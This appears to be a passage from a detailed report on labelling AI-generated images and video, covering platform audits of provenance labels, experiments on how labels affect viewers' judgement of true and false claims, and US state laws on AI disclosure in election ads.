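In March 2026, Indicator published a second audit, using more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved, and Google was attaching C2PA records more consistently. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) describes a third test, run on 21 September 2026, after new EU and Californian rules on marking AI output had taken effect. The researchers made 17 files with ten AI tools, uploaded all of them to three platforms and only the eight videos to YouTube, and checked for labels a day later. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%.

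| Platform | Labelled in Indicator's March 2026 audit | Labelled in September 2026 by Rijsbosch and colleagues' count |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |
| YouTube | about 50% | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| TikTok | about a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| X | not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |

These scores depend heavily on which generators the testers chose. According to IPTC, LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI in March but nothing from Meta. Pinterest recognised material from OpenAI and Meta but not from Google. Each platform would therefore score 67% if each company supplied a third of the files. Both would have scored 100% on OpenAI files alone, and LinkedIn would have scored zero on Meta files alone.

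For the same reason, the rise between Indicator's two audits is hard to interpret. The October test included videos from TikTok's own tool, which the March test left out. Google had also begun to attach its records more reliably, so a platform could have scored better in March without changing anything itself.

Instagram's jump from 14% to 82% is too large to be chance, though the different mix of generators may explain part of it. In March, IPTC thought Instagram was reading the tag that Meta's generator writes but not C2PA records. In September, Instagram labelled all the files from Google, OpenAI and Grok, which had C2PA records, so Meta has probably started to read them. YouTube labelled all of OpenAI's material in March but missed the one OpenAI video in September, though a single file is weak evidence of a decline.

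### Where the label disappears

An AI video can lose its label at several points between the generator and the viewer's screen.

Sometimes the generator doesn't attach a provenance record. In October 2025, the developer version of OpenAI's Sora added neither a visible watermark nor Content Credentials, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). OpenAI may have since added Content Credentials, because the clip that Rijsbosch and colleagues made in its developer playground had them. But their two files from another company, Luma, had only a visible watermark.

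Other generators write the record in a form that some platforms don't read. Meta's generator marks its images with Digital Source Type, a tag in a photo file's ordinary metadata. Google and OpenAI use the same vocabulary but put it inside a C2PA manifest. In March, Instagram recognised some of the Meta images, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube recognised none. Google and OpenAI also used different versions of the C2PA standard, and Pinterest could read only the simpler version, which OpenAI used. IPTC recommends that every generator write both the tag and the manifest. That looks easy to do, since the companies already share a vocabulary. It is odd that Meta hadn't done it, given that it sits on C2PA's steering committee.

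The person posting the file can also destroy the record by accident. In *The Indicator Guide to AI labels*, Mantzarlis (2025) reports that in his own tests, saving an AI video on his laptop before uploading it elsewhere removed the information many platforms rely on, and so did cropping.

The Washington Post made one video with Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials, and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credentials, and only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real.

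One clip can't establish how often a platform fails, and some of the companies tested hadn't promised to label AI video using these records. TikTok and LinkedIn had, but Meta and Pinterest had promised to use them only to label images, and Snapchat had no apparent connection with the standard. A Google spokeswoman replied that Content Credentials were one part of the company's approach and that "adoption will take time". Most of the other companies didn't respond.

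A platform that removes the record can still label the video, because its software can read the record first. But when someone downloads the clip and posts it on another site, that site receives a file without the record. Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own posts where they could and found that in September 2026 the platforms still stripped most of the original signals. The marks used by Google's and OpenAI's own checkers survived. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI record into the downloaded files, so its labels could follow a video to other sites.

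A platform may also read the record and show nothing. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe and helped lead C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. An outside tester can't distinguish this from a failure to read the data. In September, for example, TikTok labelled neither of the OpenAI files, although both had Content Credentials. TikTok had joined C2PA's steering committee two months earlier and names these records as one of its detection methods.

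Finally, platforms may put the notice where few viewers look. YouTube's warning on the Sora clip was in the description, which viewers had to open, and read "Altered or synthetic content" without mentioning AI. In May 2026, YouTube moved the label for realistic AI content to just below the player on long videos and onto the picture itself on Shorts, its short vertical videos. Notices about cartoons and slight alterations stayed in the description.

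In *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) found that Instagram's web version didn't show the official AI label at all in June 2025. It did by August 2026, but Rijsbosch and colleagues found that only 60% of Instagram's labels were visible without opening the post's description, compared with 82% on YouTube and all on TikTok and X.

### Labels on the deepfakes people post

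Upload tests use files straight from the generator, but people who post deepfakes may have cropped, re-saved or deliberately cleaned theirs. To see what happens to ordinary posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube at the end of August 2026. They searched for words such as "war", "police" and "trump", and for a few AI terms such as "deepfake". They examined a random sample of 500 by eye and identified 75 deepfakes.

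Of these, 43 came from the searches on public affairs and other sensitive subjects, and only 14 of them (33%) carried a platform's AI label. Labels were much more common on posts found with the AI search terms, perhaps because people who write "deepfake" in a caption aren't trying to deceive viewers. The deepfakes with available view counts had a median of 160,000 views.

The sample had only 43 posts, so the true rate for this kind of material could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 48%. It may also be lower than the sample suggests, because the researchers counted a post as synthetic only if they could see clear signs of it. They probably missed the most convincing fakes, and someone careful enough to remove the visible signs might also remove the record. They also used the EU's broad definition of a deepfake, which could cover a realistic but imaginary storm as well as fabricated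 war footage, so the 33% isn't a rate for political deception.

The year before, Stanusch and colleagues had found labels on about half of the AI content in TikTok's top search results and on 23% of Instagram's (three of 13 posts). They counted every kind of AI imagery, including harmless material, so the two studies can't show whether labelling of deepfakes got better or worse.

When automatic labelling fails, platforms rely on the person posting to disclose AI content, and their rules differ. TikTok and YouTube require creators to disclose realistic AI content. Instagram requires this for realistic video and audio, but not still images. X gives users a label but doesn't require them to use it, although it prohibits some kinds of deceptive synthetic media. An Instagram user who posts an AI-generated news photograph without a label may not be breaking any labelling rule.

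### TikTok's three billion labels

The companies prefer to publish totals. TikTok (2025) said in November 2025 that its efforts had helped label over 1.3 billion videos. By July 2026 the total was over 3 billion "pieces of content", according to C2PA (2026).

These numbers are large, but they don't measure how likely a viewer is to see a label on an AI video. Calculating that requires dividing the number of labelled AI items by the total number of AI items on TikTok. Three billion labels would be a rate of 75% if people had posted 4 billion AI items, and 25% if they had posted 12 billion. TikTok can't simply look up the total, because it includes AI items its systems didn't detect.

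The total number of labels can also more than double while the labeling rate stays the same or falls, if people post enough additional AI content. The total includes labels that creators added themselves, which made up 37% of the TikTok labels in the posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues collected. It also includes any labels placed by mistake on genuine videos.

Public records don't show whether platforms apply the labels they promised. The EU runs a database in which large platforms must report their moderation decisions, but Rijsbosch and colleagues found no way to pick out labelling decisions. Regular audits using files of known origin would be a better guide, provided the testers used the same mix of AI generators each time.

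### Human work with an AI label

Meta introduced a "Made with AI" label in May 2024, and photographers soon complained. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, found it on one of his pictures and suspected that Adobe's cropping tool had triggered it, Mezha.Media reports, citing TechCrunch. Meta also applied the label to a photograph of the Kolkata Knight Riders cricket team. In tests by the photography site PetaPixel, removing a tiny speck with Photoshop's AI tool was enough to trigger the label, according to Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers*.

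Meta's software had read these files correctly, at least where an editing program had recorded a small use of AI, but the label's wording was a problem. In Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, Meta says that the results surprised many creators, and that it changed the wording to "AI info" to cover content made or merely edited with AI. The new label is harder to call false but less useful, because it can appear on both a fabricated image of a bombing and a real one with a speck of dust removed.

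Detectors can also wrongly flag videos made without AI. YouTube began using one to label AI videos in May 2026. MacRumors' *YouTube Will Now Automatically Label AI Videos Even When Creators Don't* (2026) reports that creators who think the label is wrong can change it, unless the video came from YouTube's own AI tools or has C2PA data showing that AI generated all of it. The C2PA exception is sensible because signed C2PA data is better evidence than a detector's result. But someone who strips out that data to deceive viewers can then try to remove the label too.

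TikTok doesn't let users remove its automatic labels, which stops deceivers from stripping them but leaves honest creators with little recourse when a label is wrong. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) studied the policies of 40 platforms and found that only two, Pinterest and Vimeo, described a way to appeal against an AI label on human-made work. Creators were still complaining in August 2026, when YPulse's *Creators are stressed about incorrect AI content labels* described some who pride themselves on avoiding AI and regard a mistaken badge as a "scarlet letter".

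Nobody seems to have measured how common these mistakes are. Indicator, The Washington Post and Rijsbosch's team uploaded only AI-generated files, so their tests couldn't detect AI labels on genuine content. In the hand-checked sample, five posts had a platform's AI label although the researchers had found no clear sign of AI in them. Rijsbosch and colleagues take this as evidence that they missed some sophisticated fakes. They may be right, but some of the five could equally be genuine videos with the wrong label.

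In a fairer audit, researchers would upload the fakes alongside real photographs and videos, including some with light retouching and some shaky phone footage of the kind witnesses film.

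## Experiments on what labels do to viewers' judgement

Correctly labelling every AI image would help viewers only if the labels improved their judgement. A useful label lowers belief in false claims without lowering belief in true ones.

Researchers often find that labels reduce trust, but lower trust does not always make viewers' judgements more accurate. Suppose viewers believe 40% of false posts and 70% of true ones, and labels lower both figures by ten percentage points. If half of the posts are false, viewers' accuracy stays at 65%. If only one post in ten is false, it falls from 69% to 61%, because the labels make viewers doubt more true posts than false ones.

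Experiments also differ in the outcomes they measure. Some test whether viewers think an image is authentic, others whether they believe the claim beside it, and others whether a message changes their opinion. A label can help viewers judge an image's authenticity without affecting whether they believe the claim or whether the message changes their opinion.

### True and false claims, real and AI-made images

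Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, came closest to a full test. In April 2025, they showed 1,354 people in the United States and the EU 24 simulated social media posts, each with an image and a short caption. Half of the images were AI-generated and half were human-made, and half of each kind accompanied a true claim.

One AI image showed Paris streets full of rubbish, with the true claim that a refuse collectors' strike had caused it. Another accompanied the false claim that a migrant mob had stormed a hospital in Birmingham. One human-made image showed Kim Jong Un on a rollercoaster with a British diplomat, which really happened. Another accompanied the false claim that Italy had taken migrants to the Vatican.

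The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups. The first saw no labels. The second saw an "AI-generated" label on every AI image and nothing else. For the last group, the researchers deliberately mislabelled a third of the posts, so some AI images had no label and some human-made images had one. Participants then answered a yes-or-no question about each claim.

| Post | Correct judgements without labels | Change in the two groups that saw labels |
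|---|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | 82% | +3 points |
| True claim, AI image | about 45% | about −5 points |
| False claim, human-made image | about 72% | about −3 points |
| True claim, human-made image | about 35% | about +1 point, possibly chance |

The researchers published percentages only for the first row (82.1% without a label and 84.9% with one). The other figures are calculated from the rounded odds ratios in their statistical model, so they could be off by a percentage point or two.

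Labels had the intended effect in the first row, but it was small. Most participants rejected these claims even without a label, and about 15% still believed them with one.

The loss in the second row is harder to judge. An AI-generated picture of rubbish in Paris is no evidence of a strike, so a careful viewer who saw the label might reasonably have become less sure that one took place. But participants had to answer yes or no, so the experiment can't distinguish this doubt from a mistaken belief that there was no strike.

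The third row is more worrying, because participants became more likely to believe false claims that had nothing to do with AI. Across all four kinds of post, the groups that saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Their sensitivity (d′, where zero means no ability to tell them apart) was 0.41, compared with 0.47 in the group without labels. That difference was barely statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude that labels failed to improve judgement overall than that they clearly harmed it.

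Participants rejected most of the true claims even without labels. The researchers had asked them to identify false claims. The posts also came largely from subjects that fact-checkers had investigated, which made many of the true claims sound unlikely. People scrolling through ordinary news would probably accept more of what they see.

### Overreliance and the implied truth effect

The researchers say their participants over-relied on the label. Viewers took it as a judgement on whether the claim was true, although it described only how the image was made.

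They did so even when a third of the labels were wrong. In the group with mislabelled posts, participants were more likely to believe a false claim with an AI image, presumably because some of those images had no label. Wrong labels on human-made images had no clear effect, but each participant saw only four of them, so the experiment can't show how much a mistaken AI label reduces belief in a genuine photograph.

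Before the survey, the researchers had discussed labels with 18 people in five groups. Half of them were more concerned about unlabelled AI images than about genuine pictures wrongly labelled as AI. A few reasoned that people could check a genuine picture against others of the same event. But one group worried that wrong labels on historic photographs could make people question the Holocaust or the attacks of 11 September 2001.

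Viewers can also rely too much on a label's absence. Researchers first described this implied truth effect in studies of fact-checking, where people apparently assumed that stories without warnings had been checked. AI labels can lead to a similar mistake even if the platform labels everything correctly. A genuine photograph with a false caption should have no AI label, but a viewer who expects labels to mark falsehoods may take the missing label as a sign that the caption is true.

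The results fit this explanation only partly. If viewers treated unlabelled posts as more reliable, they should also have accepted more true claims with human-made images, but the experiment found no clear rise. The researchers suggest that labels might instead have drawn people's attention to AI and away from older kinds of deception.

In *Transparency Is Not the Same as Truth*, Koltermann (2026) quotes Höltervennhoff's suggestion that labels make people "more cautious, but not necessarily more accurate". Greater caution would explain why participants rejected more claims with AI images, but not why they accepted more false claims with human-made images.

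The overall effect of labels depends on what share of the false posts people see have AI images. If the changes in the table applied to 1,000 people who each saw one false post, 200 with an AI image and 800 with a human-made one, labels would stop about 6 people from believing the AI posts but lead about 24 more to believe the others. Labels would reduce false belief overall only if more than about half of the false posts had AI images.

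That balance matters because genuine images with misleading captions are common. But half the images in the experiment were AI-generated, and people might give less weight to a missing label in a feed where labels are rare.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested partial labelling more directly. In April 2025, they showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, mostly about politics. Six had genuine news photographs and six had AI-generated or AI-altered images, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. A control group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI images, chosen at random, carried a label. Participants judged whether the events shown had really happened.

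Labels made AI images seem less authentic, by about 0.27 standard deviations. Seeing labels also made unlabelled images seem more authentic, but this effect was about a fifth as large.

This extra trust did harm only when it extended to the three unlabelled AI images. Two thirds of the unlabelled images in those groups were genuine photographs of real events, so trusting them more was an improvement.

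These figures also suggest that AI labels can be worthwhile even if a platform doesn't label every deepfake. If it labelled one in three, about the rate that Rijsbosch and colleagues found for posts on public affairs and other sensitive subjects, two unlabelled deepfakes would each gain about 0.05 in authenticity rating for every labelled one that lost 0.27. Labels would therefore still reduce belief in deepfakes overall. They would increase it only if the platform labelled fewer than about one in six. This estimate assumes that the effect on unlabelled images stays the same as labels become rarer, and it leaves out genuine photographs with false captions.

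*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people who evaluated political news posts with images. Labels made people less willing to believe and share posts with AI images, even when the claims were true. When only some posts had labels, people rated the unlabelled content as more authentic.

### Labels on text

The effects of labels on text are less consistent. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) drew its 3,861 participants from a panel recruited from randomly selected British addresses. They represented the adult population much better than the participants in most experiments in this field, who are volunteers signed up to take surveys online.

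In mid-2024, participants read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The article was mainly text with one image, and it looked like a BBC News page. For about half the participants, it ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence stating that ChatGPT had generated the report.

The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 on a five-point scale, about 4% of the scale's range. It also made people less interested in learning about the policy. It did not significantly change their support for the policy or their general concern about online misinformation.

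The experiment found no wider effects, which should reassure anyone who fears that a few AI labels will make people distrust everything. But participants all read much the same article, and the experiment didn't compare true and false versions, so we can't tell from the fall in perceived accuracy whether labels improved anyone's judgement.

Wang and colleagues also asked half of the participants to read a short explanation of generative AI before the article. Among those participants, the label lowered perceived accuracy by less. Over half of the people asked about AI had heard little or nothing about it, or weren't sure, so some of the distrust may have come from unfamiliarity. If so, labels might have a smaller effect now that far more people use AI.

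The Debrief describes another text experiment, in which more than 400 people read social media posts about science. The AI label made false posts seem more credible and correct ones less so. By contrast, Altay and Gilardi found in their earlier experiments that labels made both true and false headlines less credible. They also found no sign that labels increased trust in unlabelled headlines, so this problem may be more serious for images.

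These differences make generalising from text to pictures risky. A reader can weigh a paragraph's argument no matter who wrote it, but a news photograph is useful as evidence only if it records something that happened.

### Influence that survives the label

People may believe a label and still be persuaded by the message. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment with written arguments on four public policies, including medicine imports and college athletes' pay. According to the psychology news site PsyPost, over 1,500 Americans took part and 92% believed the label about who had written the message. The label still did not make the messages less persuasive.

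This is not necessarily a failure, because a good argument is still good if AI wrote it, and readers who judged it on its merits had no reason to change their minds. The researchers tested policy arguments rather than invented evidence, so their result doesn't show that readers would ignore a label on a fabricated event.

Viewers have less justification for still being influenced by a video when it shows a person doing something that never happened. Clark and Lewandowsky, in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, found that deepfakes could still influence people who had been warned. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes a study in which fake clips reduced support for politicians even when viewers suspected the footage was fake. Fact-checks repaired only part of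 the damage.

Those fact-checks addressed what was false, which an AI label doesn't do, yet they didn't fully restore a politician's reputation. A short notice about AI therefore seems unlikely to do so. This supports the fear that attack ads such as Paxton's can hurt an opponent despite an accurate disclaimer.

### Whether people notice the label

In most experiments, participants judge one post at a time, with the label close to the picture. In *Signals of Provenance*, Ide, Park and colleagues (2025) instead studied how people look for signs of AI on real platforms. They interviewed 15 sighted people and 13 who were blind or had low vision, and asked them to share their screens while exploring AI-generated posts on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram.

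| Possible sign of AI use | Sighted participants who used it, of 15 | Blind or low-vision participants who used it, of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Visible mark on the picture | 8 | 0 |
| Creator's description | 8 | 3 |
| Comments | 6 | 1 |
| Hashtags | 4 | 4 |
| Platform's one-line label | 5 | 0 |
| Platform's notice inside the description | 1 | 1 |

Both groups often missed the platforms' own labels and relied more on what creators and other users had written. This is risky because someone who wants to deceive viewers controls the title and description. Comments can help, but participants found them contradictory. The table doesn't reliably show how often people notice labels in daily life, because the sample was small and the researchers chose the posts.

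Some labels were easy to miss because of their design. Instagram's app alternated between the AI notice and the post's location in the same place. One participant said that after reading "New York" she wouldn't look there again. At the time, YouTube's notice was still hidden inside the description.

Blind participants faced further obstacles. Many used a screen reader, software that reads a page aloud, and its voice competed with the sound of videos that played automatically. They could learn from Instagram's automatic image descriptions that a woman was standing in a subway station, but not that AI had generated her. They wanted to learn about AI use before the video started, from a properly marked heading near the top of the page. Even large text embedded in the picture did not help them.

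*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) measured attention more precisely, using eye tracking and scalp sensors that record the brain's electrical activity (EEG). In a laboratory, 30 people looked at real and AI-generated faces that had no label, a "Made with AI" label or a "Made by a human" label. Some of the labels were deliberately wrong.

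When an AI face had a label in the corner, participants' eyes stopped on the image about 4% more often, but each stop was about 5% shorter, and total viewing time barely changed. A label therefore seems to change how people divide their attention.

The EEG evidence is weaker. Brain responses did not clearly differ between real and AI-generated faces. Labels appeared to increase an early response linked to attention, and wrong labels appeared to increase a later response linked to reconsidering what one has seen. But the plausible range for each effect included zero, so these effects may not be real.

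Mitrevska and colleagues argue that viewers who can't tell real faces from AI-generated ones have to rely on the label. Their experiment is poor evidence for this, because they had first looked for AI faces that people consistently recognised as artificial. Finding no difference in the EEG also doesn't prove that participants couldn't tell the faces apart. The study didn't test whether labels changed what anyone believed about a news event.

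### Wording, placement and detail

Researchers distinguish process-based labels, such as "AI-generated", which describe how an image was made, from harm-based labels, such as "misleading", which warn about its possible effect.

A label's wording changes what people understand by it. In a 2023 study by Epstein and colleagues, summarised by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, participants correctly connected "AI generated" and "AI manipulated" with AI. They took "manipulated" and "deepfake" to mean that somebody intended to mislead. "Manipulated" is therefore a poor general label for AI content. It would imply that the maker of a harmless illustration meant to deceive, and it doesn't show whether AI was involved, because people can manipulate a photograph without it.

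The word "altered" can leave viewers unsure whether AI was involved. One of Ide's participants read YouTube's notice about "altered or synthetic content" and concluded that somebody had edited the video, but not necessarily that AI had generated it. Another called the wording "legalese". Like Meta's "AI info" label, YouTube's phrase covers both invented scenes and trivial edits.

Harm-based labels can be more direct, but somebody has to judge the content before applying them, whereas software can add "AI-generated" automatically.

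In Pawelczyk and colleagues' experiment, both the "AI-generated" and "Misleading" labels made AI images seem less authentic. But the full "Misleading" label also mentioned AI, so the experiment didn't test that word on its own. Earlier American research suggested that firmer words such as "False" might work better. Such words seem suitable when a fact-checker has established that a claim is false, but very unsuitable for labelling every image made with AI.

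Position and appearance also affect how people respond to a label. A 2025 study by Gamage and colleagues compared ten label designs that varied in position, colour, icons, tone and detail. According to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, every design led participants to believe that AI had generated or edited the content, but some designs inspired more trust than others. This suggests that a simple notice is enough to tell viewers that AI was involved, provided they see it.

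The participants in Ide and colleagues' interviews preferred a label near the top of the post, in the same position on every platform. A consistent position would save people from searching for the label. It might also help them notice when a post has no label, although this could strengthen the implied truth effect.

People disagree about how much detail a label should give. Some of Ide's participants wanted to know whether AI had made the voice, the person or only the background, and which tool the creator had used, but they also wanted the label to be short. Participants in Höltervennhoff's discussion groups suggested separate labels for generated and edited images, but one participant worried that this would become too complicated.

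A short label that viewers can open for more detail seems a sensible compromise, as long as they can see from the first line whether AI generated the scene or only edited part of it. "AI generated this scene" and "AI edited the background" are both short enough to fit there. If viewers had to open an "AI info" button to learn which applies, most would see only the least useful part of the message.

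### Tests of provenance displays

A provenance display can give viewers much more information than an AI label. For example, it can show when an old photograph with a new caption was taken. Experiments on AI labels can't show whether people would notice the date or understand what it meant.

Feng and colleagues ran an early test of provenance displays in 2023, with 595 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. The displays often led participants to doubt deceptive images, especially when they showed that somebody had combined several pictures. But when a display showed that the provenance record was incomplete or invalid, participants sometimes disbelieved honest images too.

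That second result matters because ordinary editing and compression often damage the provenance records of authentic files. A technically correct warning can then lead viewers to reject a genuine picture.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that Feng's participants confused the credibility of the provenance record with the credibility of the image. A display that showed only a green tick or a red cross would probably encourage this confusion.

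Few newer experiments seem to have tested Content Credentials with the public. In their report for Microsoft, Young and colleagues still listed basic questions for future research, including how people respond when only some content has provenance information. People will see that mixture for years, even if signing becomes much more common.

Only a few of the 18 participants in the discussion groups mentioned information stored in the file when asked how a platform might identify AI images, which is some evidence that people aren't familiar with the idea. Once the researchers had explained this method, many participants preferred it because it didn't depend on users being honest or on an AI detector. Some were then surprised by how easily anyone could remove the information.

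Höltervennhoff and colleagues also suggest finding ways to certify authentic content, such as YouTube's "Captured with a camera" notice. They cite an analysis of 67 papers that found people are more likely to doubt true news than to believe false news. A notice that content is authentic could therefore address a more common mistake than an AI warning does. But viewers might distrust genuine recordings that lack the notice, or take the notice as proof that a recording's caption is true. Experiments should test both possibilities before platforms use such notices widely.

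### The case for labelling anyway

The best argument for AI labels is that people want to know when a realistic image is synthetic, and with a label they can find out without any expertise. Many participants in Höltervennhoff's groups still supported labels after learning how they could fail. Some wanted them for reasons unrelated to misinformation, such as distinguishing an artist's work from a generated picture.

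Labels also slightly reduced belief in false claims shown with AI images, the case that concerns people most. Stopping three viewers in a hundred from believing a fake could matter when it reaches millions. Software can apply an AI label as soon as somebody uploads a marked file, which helps because fact-checkers can't examine every image.

For now, labels may also do limited harm to the credibility of true claims. Höltervennhoff and colleagues point out that most news agencies don't illustrate articles with realistic AI images, so few accurate news reports would need a label. This applies less to political campaigns, which do use AI scenes to illustrate things that opponents really said or did. Voters might dismiss a true accusation because of the label, though a campaign could avoid this by showing the original recording or document.

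Critics reply that labels can create a false sense of security. For example, someone may stop worrying about an elderly relative because the platform now labels AI images, even though most of the falsehoods the relative sees are old photographs with new captions. Höltervennhoff and colleagues share this concern and recommend that platforms keep other protections, explain what labels mean and let creators appeal.

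This evidence supports labels more strongly as honest disclosure than as a defence against misinformation. Labels meant to counter misinformation would need better wording. A notice such as "AI generated this image. Nobody has checked the claim" might discourage viewers from treating the label as a judgement on whether the claim is true, but it would need testing, ideally on true and false claims with both AI-generated and real images.

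Labels may also affect what creators do. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which labelled content received fewer likes, comments or similar responses. Gamage and colleagues found no such fall. If creators expect a label to reduce their audience, some will avoid disclosing their use of AI. The most honest creators would then lose viewers, and the unlabelled posts would include more AI images.

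### The missing field evidence

All of these studies took place in surveys, interviews or laboratories, where participants usually had to look at each post. People on a phone may scroll past a label without reading it, so the experiments could overstate the effect of labels on both false and true claims.

A platform could test how labels affect judgement by randomly showing them to some users and hiding them from others, then asking both groups about the events in the posts. The test would need many participants because the effects are small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct judgements from 82% to 85%, researchers would need about 2,400 people in each group if everyone judged one post. If only one viewer in five noticed the label, the average rise would shrink to 0.6 points and each group would need over 60,000 people. A platform with a billion users could easily recruit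 that many, but most university researchers could not.

Such a trial should run for months, because people may notice a label in its first week and later ignore it. They might also learn what it means, or lose confidence in it after seeing it on photographs they know to be genuine.

It should also include real recordings that somebody falsely calls AI-generated. Regular use of accurate labels might help people reject such a claim, because they would expect a synthetic video to have a label. Or labels might keep reminding people that videos can be fake, which would make the claim easier to believe. None of these experiments tested which effect is more likely.

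## US state laws on disclosing AI in election ads

Campaigns have a reason not to disclose their use of AI. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) cites an experiment in which voters who saw a disclosure of AI in campaign materials considered the candidates less authentic and less trustworthy. Many US states therefore require disclosure.

In February 2026, Connecticut Public (2026) reported that 26 states regulated deepfakes in political campaigns. By June, the number was more than 30, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), an overview by the law firm Wiley Rein. Some of the increase may reflect different counting methods, because Wiley Rein includes general rights over a person's voice and likeness, which a candidate in Montana or Virginia could use to sue.

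### What the laws cover

Most of the laws require a notice that viewers can see or hear, but a few ban the material. These examples come mainly from Gueorguieva and colleagues' list of laws that 26 states enacted between 2019 and 2025.

| State | Main rule | When it applies | Penalty or remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Ban | 30 days before an election | Up to a year in jail, a $4,000 fine, or both |
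| Minnesota | Ban | 90 days before an election or party convention, and during absentee voting | Jail or a fine; a guilty state or local candidate also loses the nomination or office |
| Mississippi | Disclosure | 90 days before an election | Up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine |
| Colorado | Disclosure, including metadata | 90 days before an election | At least 10% of the money spent advertising the deepfake |
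| Oregon | Disclosure | All year | A fine of up to $10,000 |
| New York | Disclosure | All year | The candidate shown can sue |

Colorado and Washington also require disclosures in the file's metadata. In Colorado, the metadata must include the tool used to make the deepfake and the date and time it was made. Platforms usually strip metadata from uploads, so it would help an investigator who obtained the campaign's original file more than a voter who saw the ad on Facebook.

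Most of the laws apply only to "materially deceptive" media. California's version covers digitally created or altered audio and pictures that a reasonable person would mistake for an authentic record. The material must also show something that didn't happen, such as a candidate saying words he never said, and be likely to harm his reputation or chances of winning, so an AI-generated sunset behind a slogan would not qualify.

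How long before an election a law applies can matter as much as its definition. The Texas ban covers only the 30 days before an election. Ken Paxton's ad with a synthetic James Talarico was online by 9 September 2026, 55 days before the election, so its release fell outside that period. Showing the ad again in October could have fallen within it. But the ban also requires intent to deceive voters, which would be hard to prove for an ad with an AI notice.

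The laws generally apply to anyone who publishes the material, including private individuals. New York requires "actual knowledge" that the media is deceptive, so a voter who shares a deepfake in good faith doesn't break the law. Minnesota's ban also covers people who reasonably should have known. In most states the candidate shown can sue the ad's sponsor, but in Maryland only the state can act.

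State laws usually exempt satire. Oregon and New York do not require it to carry a disclosure, but California exempted it only if it carried a prescribed notice.

### Jonathan Lockwood's videos in Oregon

Jonathan Lockwood, who lost a Republican congressional primary in Oregon in May 2026, posted several unlabeled AI-generated videos of his opponents. *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law* (VanderHart, 2026) describes one in which the Democratic congresswoman Janelle Bynum hands the keys to a girls' locker room to a drag queen. In another, Bynum and Governor Tina Kotek menace terrified children in an apparent satanic ritual. A Democratic candidate from another district complained, and the Secretary of State's office opened an investigation.

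Oregon's law requires a label on a depiction that a reasonable person would believe shows a real individual's appearance, speech or conduct, but that "did not actually occur". The ritual in this video didn't occur, but no reasonable person would believe it did, because Kotek's eyes glow red, Bynum has claws, and blood pours from the mouth of a goat statue. If the test is whether viewers would believe the event happened, the state loses on this video whether or not it is satire.

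The locker-room video is harder to judge because its setting is ordinary. Still, Bynum wears an exaggerated McDonald's uniform, a reference to the restaurants she used to run, and the doors swing unnaturally. Commenters quickly pointed out that both videos were AI-generated.

The state could argue for a more literal reading, in which viewers only have to believe that the person shown is a real individual. Bynum and Kotek are real people whom voters could recognise, so even the ritual would need a label unless the satire exemption applied. But this reading would also cover almost any AI cartoon of a politician, which lawmakers worried about deepfakes probably didn't want.

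Another of Lockwood's posts appeared to show rioters in Portland swarming supporters of President Trump. A realistic version of that scene could mislead voters more than a demon with claws. But Oregon's definition is about people, so the law might not cover an invented event that shows no particular individual.

The law can apply to flattering images, though. Oregon was also investigating whether a county commission candidate had used AI-generated images of herself. Both investigations were still open in July, after voters had rejected Lockwood. A fine might deter other candidates, but it would come too late to inform the people who voted after seeing his videos.

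### Bruce Blakeman's ads in New York

New York's definition looks broader. The part quoted by City & State (2026) includes "any technological representation of speech or conduct" created or modified with AI or other software. According to 404 Media, a notice must appear on the media itself in an easily readable font and say that the image, video or audio "has been manipulated". The law firm Greenberg Traurig lists exemptions for satire, for news reports that carry the notice, and for platforms that make a good-faith effort to check.

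Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor, used AI in many of his campaign videos. In May his campaign posted one without a disclaimer. When City & State asked about it, the campaign said the satire exemption applied. City & State's *State Democratic Party files formal complaint over Blakeman’s AI use* (2026) reports that the state Democratic Party's chair, Jay Jacobs, asked the Board of Elections in August to act. Newsday reports that he also argued the board couldn't let a campaign that flouted the law receive public matching funds.

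Some of Blakeman's ads showed Governor Kathy Hochul and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, as *South Park* characters. The satire defence is strong for these ads, since nobody would think a cartoon was a recording. It would be weaker for an ad that showed a realistic Hochul saying something plausible, even if the ad was meant to be funny. The board would therefore have to judge each video separately.

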